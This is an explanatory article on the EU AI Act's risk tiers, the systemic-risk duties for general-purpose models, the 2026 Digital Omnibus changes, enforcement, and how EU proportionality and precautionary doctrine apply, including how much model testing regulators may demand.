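# Risk tiers and systemic-risk designation in the EU AI Act: are the duties proportionate, and to what?

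## What the AI Act regulates and who enforces it

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, the last main one beginning in August 2028. As an EU regulation, it binds companies and public bodies in all 27 member states directly, without national laws to implement it. The Act sorts AI by risk and places heavier duties on the riskier kinds. A spam filter faces almost no duties, while software that ranks job applicants will face a long list. Developers of the most capable models have a separate set of duties because those models may pose what the Act calls "systemic risk". Whether these duties are proportionate depends on whether one measures them against the danger of catastrophe, harm to individual rights and product safety, market reach, or the size of the firm.

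### Systems, models and who answers for them

The AI Act distinguishes general-purpose AI models from AI systems, and providers from deployers. In the case of a tool that screens job applications, a developer first trains a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by processing vast amounts of it. This is a general-purpose AI model, and the developer is its provider. A software company then builds the screening tool on the model, adding an interface, instructions for scoring CVs and a link to an employer's files. The finished tool is an AI system, and the software company is its provider. The employer, which buys the tool and uses it to choose whom to interview, is the system's deployer.

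The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the Act's exact definitions. An AI system is machine-based, works with some degree of autonomy, and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. A general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", performs many distinct tasks competently and can be built into many different systems. The definition excludes models still in research, development or prototyping that have not yet reached the market. A provider is whoever develops a system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, for money or for free. Providers can be based anywhere, so a Californian developer becomes one once it offers its model in the EU. A deployer is a person or body that uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use.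 An applicant who has a chatbot polish a CV therefore has no role under the Act.

One firm can hold several roles. A developer that puts a chat window on its own model is the provider of both a model and a system. The Act has no separate category for AI agents, which are programs that carry out longer tasks with little supervision. The European Commission reasons in its published answers that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and will also count as a system, since it usually has an interface. Both sets of rules then apply to it.

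The line between models and systems is less sharp than the terms suggest. The Act defines "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model". JD Supra's *Zooming in on AI* draws a rough definition from the recitals, in which a model is an essential part of a system but not a system itself. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reports that definitions of "model" are sparse and often derivative across governance frameworks generally, which makes it hard to assign distinct duties to the providers of models and of systems. If the software company retrains the language model on past hiring decisions, or the developer ships it with content filters and a search function attached, it is unclear from Article 3 alone where the model ends.

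It still makes practical sense to keep the roles apart, because the developer cannot know every way customers will use the model, and the software company that knows the use had no part in the training.

### Aims and legal basis

According to the European Commission's *Article 1* page, the Act aims to improve the functioning of the internal market, promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI and support innovation. It is also meant to keep people's health, safety and fundamental rights well protected, along with democracy, the rule of law and the environment. This protection is against the harmful effects of AI *systems*. General-purpose models appear only later, in the list of the Act's contents, as something that providers place on the market. Article 1 does not mention catastrophe or systemic risk, but that alone does not settle what the duties are for, because "health" and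 "safety" are broad enough to cover an engineered pandemic or a failed power grid.

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power. For the AI Act, that power comes mainly from Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which allows the EU to align national laws so that the internal market works. Some rules on police use of biometrics rest on Article 16, which covers data protection. In the Act's preamble, *Recital 3 Consistent and high level of protection* (ai-act-law.eu) gives the legislators' reason: if each country wrote its own AI rules, the market could fragment and firms would lose legal certainty.

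Article 114 is a market legal basis, but it also obliges the Commission to start from a high level of protection when it proposes measures on health, safety, the environment or consumers. *The role of Article 114 TFEU in balancing fundamental rights* (2025) argues that the article's role has shifted from merely facilitating a common market to constructing a "common regulated market" with public-interest objectives built in, above all fundamental rights. Even on that reading, the market basis shapes the Act. Many duties apply when a product reaches the market, and many of the procedures for high-risk systems, such as conformity assessments and CE marking, come from product-safety law.

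Article 3(2) of the AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, defines risk by combining how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. The definition includes no formula or unit. A regulator can't tell from it whether to treat a one-in-ten chance of 100 deaths the same as a one-in-100,000 chance of a million deaths, though both come to ten expected deaths. It also gives no way to weigh a death against an unfair rejection by an employer.

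### Two ladders

The Act in effect contains two separate systems of tiers. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024), a guide from an association of privacy professionals, notes that the chapter on general-purpose models takes a different approach from the rest of the law.

| Ladder | Sorted by | Levels, heaviest first |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Use | Prohibited practices; high-risk systems; systems with transparency duties; minimal or no risk |
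| General-purpose AI models | Capability | Models with systemic risk; all other general-purpose models |

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview classes CV-sorting software as high-risk, along with exam scoring and robot-assisted surgery. This classification applies whether the software uses a small language model or the most capable one on the market. The language model is classified separately, and its level doesn't depend on whether customers use it to screen applicants or write recipes. A single product can therefore carry duties under both classifications, owed by different companies for different reasons.

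### The timetable and the Digital Omnibus

The main dates, as they stand in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, are these:

- 2 February 2025: the definitions, the duty to promote AI literacy among staff and the first eight prohibitions.
- 2 August 2025: the duties of providers of general-purpose models.
- 2 August 2026: most remaining rules, including transparency duties, and the start of the Commission's enforcement of the model duties.
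- 2 December 2026: a ninth prohibition, on systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent or child sexual abuse material.
- 2 December 2027: high-risk duties for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses (Annex III), such as hiring.
- 2 August 2028: high-risk duties for AI in products that already have EU safety rules (Annex I), such as medical devices.

Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply (European Commission, 2025). High-risk systems already on sale get a more generous exemption. If a company first sells its screening tool in November 2027, for example, the high-risk duties will not apply to that tool until the company significantly changes its design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

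The last two dates on the list are new and come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act to simplify its application. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), and Parliament and Council adopted it in June 2026. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties for hiring tools and similar systems would have begun, and delayed those duties by sixteen months. It also delayed the duties for AI in regulated products by twelve months from 2 August 2027, the original date given in FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

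The legislators explained the delay in the recitals. Technical standards, which translate a general requirement into something an engineer can test, were late, as were the national authorities and the bodies that assess whether a system conforms. Companies would have had to work out for themselves what the law required, and recital 2 refers to a compliance burden "heavier than expected". Recital 40 adds that keeping the original date risked a significant rise in costs. The legislators' reasons did not include any finding that hiring tools or medical software were less dangerous than they had thought in 2024. Recital 2 promises simplification without any reduction in the level of protection, which is hard to reconcile with the delay, at least for the people whom such systems will assess in the meantime.

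The Omnibus also added the ninth prohibition, extended several reliefs for small firms to somewhat larger ones, softened the AI literacy duty and widened the circumstances in which firms may process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias. It did not change Articles 51 to 55, which govern how the Commission classifies general-purpose models and what their providers must do. As of December 2026, therefore, the duties on the most capable models are in force and enforceable, while those on the screening tool are a year away. The gap reflects how ready the standards and authorities were, not a judgment about which systems are more dangerous.

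### Who enforces the Act

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models. Article 3 treats any reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. The Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the Office and can alert it to models that may pose systemic risks. National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, including high-risk ones.

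By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission of a single contact point for market surveillance, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). This supports the legislators' complaint about delay, though the member states caused part of the delay themselves.

The Omnibus also changed which AI systems the AI Office supervises and which it leaves to national authorities. The AI Office now has sole charge of most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It also has sole charge of AI systems within the very large online platforms and search engines designated under the EU's Digital Services Act. Exceptions include regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. A national authority therefore supervises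 a screening tool from an independent software company, but the AI Office supervises an identical tool if the language model's own developer provides it.

### The Act, the guidelines and the Code

The AI Act is binding law, and breaches of it can lead to fines. Its recitals are not binding on their own, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles. The Commission can also change certain details of the Act through delegated acts, which are binding unless Parliament or the Council objects.

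The Commission has published guidelines on how it interprets the Act, including the definition of an AI system and the prohibited practices. They create no new duties, and the Court of Justice of the EU may interpret an article differently. They matter in practice because the Commission also enforces the rules for models, so a provider that follows its guidelines has good reason to expect that the Commission will not act against it. Under the amended Act, member states must also take the guidelines into account when they set and apply penalties.

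The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), published in July 2025, is voluntary. Providers that sign it may rely on it to show that they meet their duties under the Act. A harmonised standard offers providers that follow it stronger protection, a "presumption of conformity". An authority must then treat them as complying with the duties the standard covers unless it can show otherwise. In recital 41 of the Omnibus, the legislators wrote that codes have "limited legal effect" and grant no such presumption. They therefore removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal implementing act. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publishes its view.

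The Act's binding articles on general-purpose models are short and general, and most of the concrete measures are in the Code, which no provider has to sign. A provider that does not sign must still comply with the Act in full, and must show the Commission another adequate way of doing so.

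## What proportionality requires in EU law

Proportionality is a general principle of EU law, found in Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, that limits how heavily the EU's institutions may burden people and companies. Feshti and Golemi write in *Impact of the European Court of Justice on the principle of proportionality* that the principle confines the institutions to what is necessary to achieve the objectives of the treaties, and that the Court of Justice has recognised it since the 1950s. Parliament and Council had to respect it when they wrote the AI Act's duties, and the Commission must respect it each time it applies them, for example when it asks a developer to run a particular test on a model.

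### Suitability, necessity and balance

A much-cited statement of the proportionality test comes from the European Court of Justice's judgment in *The Queen v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte Fedesa* (1990). In 1988 the Council had banned the use of certain hormones in livestock farming. Fedesa, a federation of animal-health companies, challenged the ban before the English High Court along with several drug makers and others, and the High Court asked the Court of Justice whether the ban was valid.

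The Court replied that a ban on an economic activity must be appropriate and necessary to achieve a legitimate aim. If several measures would work, the legislature must choose the least onerous. The disadvantages of the chosen measure must also not be out of proportion to the aim. Lawyers usually divide this test into three steps.

A measure is suitable if it can achieve its aim. The companies said the hormone ban could not work in practice and would create a dangerous black market. The Court accepted that natural hormones, which are present in all meat, might hide the banned ones in laboratory tests, but it pointed to other methods of control that EU law already required. It also doubted that a partial ban would be any better at preventing a black market.

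A measure is necessary only if no less restrictive measure would achieve its aim equally well. Here the companies proposed information and advice to calm worried consumers. But the Council also wanted to remove the trade barriers caused by differing national rules on hormones, and the Court held that the Council could reasonably conclude that leaflets and labels would not achieve this.

The balance test requires that the burden not be excessive compared with the benefit. The Court dealt with this step in one sentence, finding the aims important enough to justify "even substantial negative financial consequences for certain traders". It did not quantify the traders' losses or the benefit to health.

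### How closely the courts look

The test is strictly worded, but the Court applied it leniently. Where the legislature has to make political and economic choices, the Court will strike down a measure only if it is "manifestly inappropriate" to its aim. The companies in *Fedesa* argued that scientific evidence showed the five disputed hormones were safe. The Court declined to examine that evidence. Disagreement among national authorities about the danger was enough to leave the decision with the Council.

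The *Vodafone* judgment of 2010 shows what helps a measure pass the proportionality test. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The Roaming Regulation is valid* (2010), four mobile operators challenged a cap on the price of calls made abroad. The average price had been €1.15 a minute, more than five times the cost of providing the wholesale service. The cap was temporary, and the Commission had studied the alternatives exhaustively before proposing it. A limit on wholesale prices alone might not have lowered prices for customers. The Court found the cap proportionate even if some operators lost money. The cap's legal basis was the predecessor of Article 114 TFEU, which is the main legal basis of the AI Act.

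The closest precedent for the AI Act's rules on models is the EU General Court's *Amazon EU Sàrl v Commission* (2025), in which Amazon unsuccessfully challenged the designation of its online store under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, on the ground that platforms of that size can cause "systemic risks". The Commission designated Amazon's store in April 2023. Amazon's duties then included assessing those risks, paying for an independent audit, publishing a searchable archive of its advertisements and offering recommendations that do not rely on profiling.

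Amazon argued that lighter rules would have been enough. The court answered that a less restrictive option does not by itself make a law disproportionate, because only a manifestly inappropriate measure is disproportionate. This standard leaves little of the necessity test as worded in *Fedesa*. The court still examined Amazon's alternatives and found that none would work as well. One was to judge platforms by qualitative criteria instead of by their number of users. The Commission had rejected this because a case-by-case approach could create legal uncertainty and would take longer and cost more, and the court found that reason sufficient.

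The EU General Court was equally lenient about costs. Amazon argued that the Commission's impact assessment had underestimated them. The court held that even if this were true, it would not invalidate the law, because the legislature does not always need an impact assessment and is never bound by one. It also noted that Amazon had given no estimate of its own for the cost of changing its IT systems. Amazon has appealed, according to Tar (2026) in *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*, so the ruling could still be overturned.

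If the reasoning stands, an AI developer could not defeat the Act's compute threshold merely by showing that another measure tracks danger better. An objection based on confidentiality might do somewhat better. When Amazon objected to disclosing confidential information, the court applied a stricter test: the interference must be limited to what is "strictly necessary", and there must be no less intrusive means reasonably available that would work as well. But the court added that interference may go further with businesses than with private individuals.

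Courts also give the Commission some discretion when it applies a law to a single case. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) cites judgments going back to 1991 for the view that an authority needs this discretion when it makes complex technical assessments that a court could not easily repeat afterwards.

A court ruling that a duty is proportionate is therefore weak evidence that the duty is well designed. The test also mostly protects those who bear a burden from bearing too much of it. If a law did far too little about a catastrophic risk, its burdens would be light, and the companies under it would have no reason to challenge it in court.

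### Acting before the evidence is complete

Nobody can show from past cases how likely an AI model is to help someone start a pandemic. EU law has a second principle for such situations, the precautionary principle. The *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) explains how the European Commission intends to use it. The treaties mention the principle only in connection with the environment, but the Commission also applies it to human, animal and plant health.

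Someone must first have identified a potentially dangerous effect, and a scientific evaluation, as complete as possible, must have left the size of the risk uncertain. A vague worry is not enough. Once both conditions hold, authorities may not use the lack of proof, or of any figure for the probability, as a reason for doing nothing. They should also take account of a minority view among scientists if the minority is credible and reputable.

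Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, give the use of an AI system to create a bioweapon as an example of an event whose probability is especially hard to measure. An estimate based only on observed frequencies may be zero, since it has not happened. Starting from a prior estimate and updating it gives a number above zero, but that number depends heavily on the starting point. Under the precautionary principle, an estimate of zero based on observed frequencies does not justify inaction, but the principle gives no rule for choosing among the positive estimates.

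Precautionary measures must still be proportionate. The European Commission wrote that they must not aim at zero risk, which rarely exists, and that authorities should consider less restrictive measures that give equivalent protection. Responses range from a research project or a public warning to a total ban, which is sometimes excessive and sometimes the only adequate option. Authorities have to compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting, in both the short and long term, and should give public health more weight than economic considerations. They must also review the measure as the science develops.

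The Commission said that an assessment of proportionality has to include delayed harm, because an effect that will surface only in ten or twenty years has to be prevented at the time of exposure. In some fields EU law goes further and reverses the burden of proof. Drugs, pesticides and food additives need approval before sale, so the company has to produce the evidence of safety. The Commission did not want to make this a general rule.

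Measures must be "proportional to the chosen level of protection", and the Commission calls choosing that level "an eminently political decision". Two legislatures with the same evidence about AI and pandemics could accept different levels of risk and write very different laws, and both laws could be proportionate. Neither principle determines how much danger from AI the EU should tolerate.

The Communication also fits some of the AI Act's concerns better than others. An engineered pathogen is plainly a matter of human health, but the Act protects people against unfair rejections by hiring software as well, and those are not a health matter.

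### Three things called proportionality

In debates about the AI Act, "proportionate" can mean that the duties are lawful under the test courts apply, that they increase with a product's risk, or that they are lighter for smaller firms. The argument for lighter duties is that a 60-page assessment that is minor work for a large company could occupy a start-up for weeks. The Act includes some relief for smaller firms.

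It is hard to say what it would mean for duties to rise with risk. Gasiola and colleagues interpret the Act's classes of AI systems as the result of two judgments. Legislators first weighed a system's potential harm against its purpose, which is why the Act bans software that infers employees' emotions at work but allows it for medical or safety reasons. They then weighed the remaining risk against the burden regulation would place on companies and authorities. Gasiola and colleagues also note that neither the Commission's 2021 impact assessment nor its later guidelines set out a specific method for calculating risk.

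Amazon's case shows how the three meanings of proportionality can diverge. Amazon argued that illegal and dangerous products turn up mainly on small marketplaces, because large ones have a reputation to protect, so it made no sense to put the extra duties on large ones. The court did not decide whether this was true. It held that even a platform with effective checks could expose a large number of people to illegal goods in future as long as it kept its 45 million users.

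To illustrate the disagreement, suppose that one in 1,000 products sold on a large marketplace is illegal, compared with one in 50 on a small one. Each purchase on the small marketplace is then 20 times as risky. But if the large marketplace has 45 million customers and the small one 100,000, each buying one product, the large one sells 45,000 illegal products and the small one 2,000. Gasiola and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in the AI Act, where the probability of harm may be tiny for a single interaction with a system but high across all its users' interactions over a year.

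On these figures, exempting the small marketplace suits its limited budget and reflects the total harm, but it gives the least protection to the customers at greatest risk. Under the court's reasoning, the exemption would still be lawful. In its proposal for the DSA, the Commission had also argued that the largest platforms could absorb the extra burden, an argument based on the size of the firm rather than on danger.

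The total harm from a marketplace tends to grow with its number of users, but this isn't necessarily true of a capable AI model. If a model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, a single user could cause a disaster, and the company offering the model might have only 30 employees. Relief for small firms would then conflict with duties that rise with risk.

### How much testing is proportionate?

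The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them for systemic risks. Some evaluations take an afternoon and others take specialists weeks, so the AI Office needs a way to decide how much it may demand. Its workshops on the question led to a paper by Mougan and colleagues, published in *Science* in February 2026. Several of its authors work at the AI Office and others at universities and research organisations such as RAND. They wrote in a personal capacity, so the paper is not Commission policy.

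The paper takes the three legal steps and applies them to a single evaluation. What counts as effectiveness is the information that the evaluation gives about a particular risk. An evaluation is suitable if it gives enough of that information, which the paper judges by four criteria:

- Realistic: the test reflects real conditions. A test of hacking ability, for instance, should include incomplete information and noisy inputs.
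- Sensitive: the test can register meaningful changes in performance. If every model scores close to 100%, or close to zero, it reveals little about progress.
- Specific: the test measures abilities that matter for the risk in question, such as a step in an actual attack.
- Rigorous: the test meets the standards of measurement science, so that it measures what it should and does so reliably.

A test can meet each of these to a greater or lesser degree. The paper leaves the required degree to case-by-case judgment, with advice from scientists.

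The necessity step also depends on an evaluation's burden, which includes the money, computing power, time and staff needed to develop and run it. The burden also includes intrusiveness, such as whether testers need access to sensitive parts of the model or have to interrupt a service customers are using. An evaluation is necessary, in the paper's sense, if no other evaluation gives at least as much information with a lower burden.

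Suppose a test's information could be scored from 0 to 100 and its whole burden expressed in euros. Test A scores 40 and costs €10,000, Test B scores 40 and costs €30,000, and Test C scores 80 and costs €200,000. Test B fails the necessity step because A gives the same information for a third of the price. A and C both pass because A is cheaper and C is more informative. Economists call the set of options that remain after this comparison a Pareto frontier. If the minimum score for suitability were 50, A would also fail, at the suitability step, whatever its price.

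In practice, each testing method forms a curve, because testers can get more information at a higher cost by running more samples or giving the model better tools. The frontier then consists of the parts of these curves where no other method gives more information for the same cost. The balancing step means choosing one point on that frontier.

### Three tests of hacking ability

The paper works through one scenario, in which a malicious actor uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. It compares three existing methods, all of which have a model attempt such tasks repeatedly in a controlled environment.

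| Method | What the model faces | Burden | What a result reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Artificial flaws, with the relevant pieces of code handed to the model | Low: self-contained and cheap to run | Failure is informative; success is only a weak sign of danger |
| BountyBench | A wider range of tasks across an attack, in conditions closer to those of security experts | Higher: several systems to set up and more computing | How far a model gets and where it fails |
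| CyberGym | A larger and more varied set of flaws, to find and exploit from start to finish | Apparently the highest | The most precise and statistically reliable picture |

According to the paper, all three can arguably be suitable for this scenario, although none covers the whole risk of AI-assisted hacking because they leave out other kinds of attack, such as breaking encryption. All three also pass the necessity step, because neither of the other two can provide the same level of information with a lighter burden.

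A regulator can therefore use the necessity step to rule out a wasteful test, but not to decide whether to accept the cheap test or insist on the expensive one. The word "necessary" is slightly misleading, since a test can be necessary in the paper's sense even if nobody needs to run it.

The decision therefore depends on the balancing step, where the paper lists two kinds of consideration. The first is the model's risk profile, meaning the latest estimate of how probable and how severe the harm is, and how reliable that estimate is. If no estimate exists yet, early signs such as the training data, the development techniques or the expected number of users can replace it. The second is the provider's capacity. The same burden is heavier for a small company, though a regulator can also consider how far the provider caused its own constraints. For example, a developer would have a weak case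 for skipping a three-week test because it had announced a release for next Monday.

One proposal is to test models in stages. A regulator might first require HonestCyberEval. If the model fails even when testers show it where to look, it is unlikely to find flaws in real software without help, and testing could stop there. If it succeeds, or if there are other signs of higher risk, the regulator might require BountyBench or CyberGym. Testing would continue until the evaluators had enough confidence in their estimate. This saves effort on weak models, but if a capable model failed because testers gave it poor tools or too few attempts, its abilities would go undetected.

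The paper doesn't say which of the three tests a provider should run. It calls that decision a normative judgment, one that science should inform, and says that it would need all the evidence and context of a real case. It also names three problems for researchers to solve:

- how much information an evaluation must give at a minimum to count as suitable;
- how to tell when two evaluations are equally effective, given that one may be more realistic and the other more rigorous, and that both have measurement error;
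- how to make evaluations cheaper and less intrusive without losing information, and how to handle the trade-offs that remain.

These are large gaps. Without an answer to the second, a regulator cannot even draw the frontier with confidence, and providers and the AI Office seem likely to dispute whose test should count.

The paper also has no rule for cases where the two considerations in the balancing step conflict. Suppose a 30-person company's model passes HonestCyberEval easily. The model's risk profile warrants CyberGym, but the company's budget favours a cheaper test. Mougan and colleagues come closest to an answer in their discussion of the precautionary principle, where they write that the need to keep testing until confidence is adequate "carries considerable weight". This implies that danger should usually outweigh budget, but they don't say by how much.

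Their framework is also limited to information. Even a perfect evaluation does not make a model safer unless someone has the duty or the power to act on the result.

### A yardstick for catastrophe

Expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, is a useful starting point for judging whether a law's duties follow the danger of catastrophe. Suppose a medical device has a 10% chance of harming 100 people, and a general-purpose model has a 0.01% chance of harming 10 million people equally badly. The expected number of victims is 10 for the device and 1,000 for the model. By this measure the model deserves a hundred times as much concern as the device, even though it will almost certainly harm nobody.

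The comparison depends on a probability that nobody can observe. If the true chance were one in a million instead of one in 10,000, the model's expected harm would also be 10. Gasiola and colleagues see a weakness here, because an extremely severe harm can fall into the lowest risk class if its estimated probability is small enough. They argue that the AI Act implicitly considers severity before probability, at least in its rules for AI systems. A law concerned with catastrophe could do the same for models, and treat the possibility of 10 million victims as enough to justify some duties before there is agreement on its probability.

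Whichever method the legislators prefer, a law scaled to catastrophe would show it in five places.

1. What triggers the duties. They would begin when a product could plausibly contribute to harm on a very large scale, whoever makes it and however few people use it. A law scaled to market reach would count users instead, and a law scaled to the size of the firm would look at staff or turnover.

2. Whether the duties grow with estimated harm. The model in the example would carry heavier duties than the device. If new evidence raised its chance of disaster from 0.01% to 0.1%, the expected harm would rise to 10,000 and the duties would rise too. A single threshold with the same duties for everyone above it would do this only crudely.

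3. Whether the duties can stop a release. Paperwork about a danger does not reduce it. At some level of risk the law would forbid the provider to release the model, or allow an authority to block it, until the risk came down.

4. Whether the duties apply before harm occurs. An applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects can appeal or receive compensation. Neither is much use after a pandemic. The duties would have to apply before the first point at which serious harm is possible, and for some models that point may come before they go on sale, while the developer is still training them or using them internally.

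5. How strong the checks and penalties are. A provider that estimates its own risks has a reason to choose the method that gives the lowest figure, which Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". Independent experts would therefore check the most important estimates. Penalties would also have to outweigh what a company gains by cutting corners. If skipping a safety measure saves €50 million and the authorities catch one offender in ten, a fine has to exceed €500 million before skipping it becomes a bad bet.

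Some of these features are also common in laws that have little to do with catastrophe. Product-safety rules for toys and lifts apply before sale, and authorities can take a dangerous toy off the market. What triggers a law's duties, and whether those duties grow with estimated harm, are better evidence of what the law is scaled to, because a law about ordinary product defects doesn't need to distinguish a remote chance of 10 million victims from a remote chance of ten.

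## Risk classes for AI systems

For AI systems, the Act's duties depend mostly on the use the provider intends. According to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, a provider must determine whether its product is an AI system and what its intended purpose is before classifying it. The intended purpose is whatever the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, so the provider has some influence over how its product is classified.

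### Prohibited practices

Article 5 bans nine practices:

- manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm;
- exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same condition about harm;
- scoring people on their social behaviour and then treating them badly in ways that are unrelated or excessive;
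- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits;
- scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV to build facial-recognition databases;
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation;
- identifying people live in public places for law enforcement, with a few exceptions such as the search for a kidnapping victim;
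- generating realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

Most of these bans cover both supplying and using the system, and breaches carry the Act's highest fines. The bans are meant mainly to protect dignity, privacy, equality and free choice. Some depend partly on probability. The ban on exploiting vulnerable people, for instance, applies only if significant harm occurs or is reasonably likely. But Gasiola and colleagues point out that the ban on live identification depends only on how severe the intrusion is. Police can't avoid the ban by showing that a particular scan will probably harm nobody.

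The Omnibus added the last ban on the list. In the recitals, EU legislators described non-consensual intimate material as sexual violence, particularly against women, and wrote that "nudification" apps enable abuse at scale.

Many general image generators could produce such pictures without safeguards, so a ban on every system with the ability would have covered a large part of the market. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider breaks the rule if it intends the system for such material. It also breaks the rule if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material out of the system without significant technical changes, and the provider has not built in reasonable safeguards. Recital 12 gives examples of safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. Safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably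 prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material. A designer who draws logos with a badly protected image generator does nothing illegal, though the generator's provider may be breaking the law. Whether a system is legal can depend on how it is engineered. A provider that removes the output filter from a lawful image generator may turn it into a prohibited system. The ban comes closer to grading systems by actual risk than most of the rules for high-risk systems do.

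### High-risk systems: the product route

An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways, the first of which depends on EU product-safety law. The European Commission explains that the system must meet two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself, and those laws must require an outside body to assess the product before sale. Annex I includes the laws on lifts, toys and medical devices, so software that looks for tumours in scans can qualify as a product in its own right. This route mostly concerns physical injury. According to the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026), the two conditions are meant to cover AI that affects the safety of these products while excluding low-risk ones.

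The Omnibus narrowed this route. The original Act defined a safety component partly as one that "fulfils a safety function", without defining that term. The legislators wrote in recital 7 that this risked making more systems high-risk than a risk-based approach could justify. A component now has a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. AI used solely for convenience, efficiency, user assistance or similar purposes unrelated to safety no longer counts.

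In a lift, software that detects a hand between the closing doors would still be a safety component, but software that decides on which floor the empty cabin should wait would normally fall outside the definition. However, another new paragraph, Article 6(1b), brings back into the definition any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The waiting-floor software would therefore count as a safety component if a fault in it could move the cabin while the doors were open.

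The narrowing is therefore smaller than it first looks. It may matter most for systems whose failure could damage only property, because the paragraph that brings systems back covers only health and safety. The Omnibus also excludes products that need an outside assessment only for reasons such as radio interference.

For makers of industrial robots and other machinery, the more important Omnibus amendment is the one that moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, which also contains the laws on cars, aircraft and ships. AI in Section B products can still be classified as high-risk, but the Act's detailed duties do not apply to it directly. The safeguards have to come from each sector's own law.

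### High-risk systems: the list of sensitive uses

The second route is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the list as exhaustive, so an unlisted use does not become high-risk just because it resembles a listed one.

| Area | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Remote identification; emotion recognition where it is legal |
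| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity |
| Education | Deciding on admissions; grading; detecting cheating in exams |
| Employment | Filtering job applications; deciding on promotion or dismissal |
| Essential services | Credit scoring; pricing life and health insurance; ranking emergency calls by urgency |
| Law enforcement | Judging the reliability of evidence; assessing the risk of reoffending |
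| Migration and borders | Helping to examine asylum and visa applications |
| Justice and democracy | Assisting judges; influencing how people vote |

Most of the list concerns decisions about individuals who have little power to contest them. According to the European Commission's *Employment* page, AI can perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination, and workplace monitoring can undermine privacy. Infrastructure and emergency calls are different because errors there can kill people.

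Who uses a system can affect its risk class as much as what the system does. Software for spotting money laundering isn't high-risk under the law-enforcement heading when an accounting firm uses it to meet its own legal duties, even though the police might use very similar software.

High-risk status brings the longest list of duties for AI systems. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable training data and check it for bias, write technical documentation, and make the system keep logs. The provider must also design the system so that people can oversee it and so that it has appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before sale, a conformity assessment must show that the system meets these requirements. For most Annex III uses, the provider carries out this assessment itself. After sale, the provider must monitor the system and report serious incidents.

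The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs and watch for problems. An employer that uses a ranking tool must tell applicants about it. Public bodies, and companies that use AI to assess credit or to price life and health insurance, must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it.

### The exceptions in Article 6(3)

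An AI system with a use listed in Annex III can still fall outside the high-risk class if it meets any one of the four conditions in *Article 6* of the EU AI Act. The European Commission's draft guidelines illustrate these conditions.

1. The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
2. It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by flagging contradictions in a finished text.
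3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review. Software that looks for anomalies in a teacher's grading would be one case.
4. It prepares the ground for an assessment, for instance by finding the legal provisions that an official will need.

None of these exceptions applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate things like their work performance, health or reliability. Such a system is always high-risk if its use is on the list.

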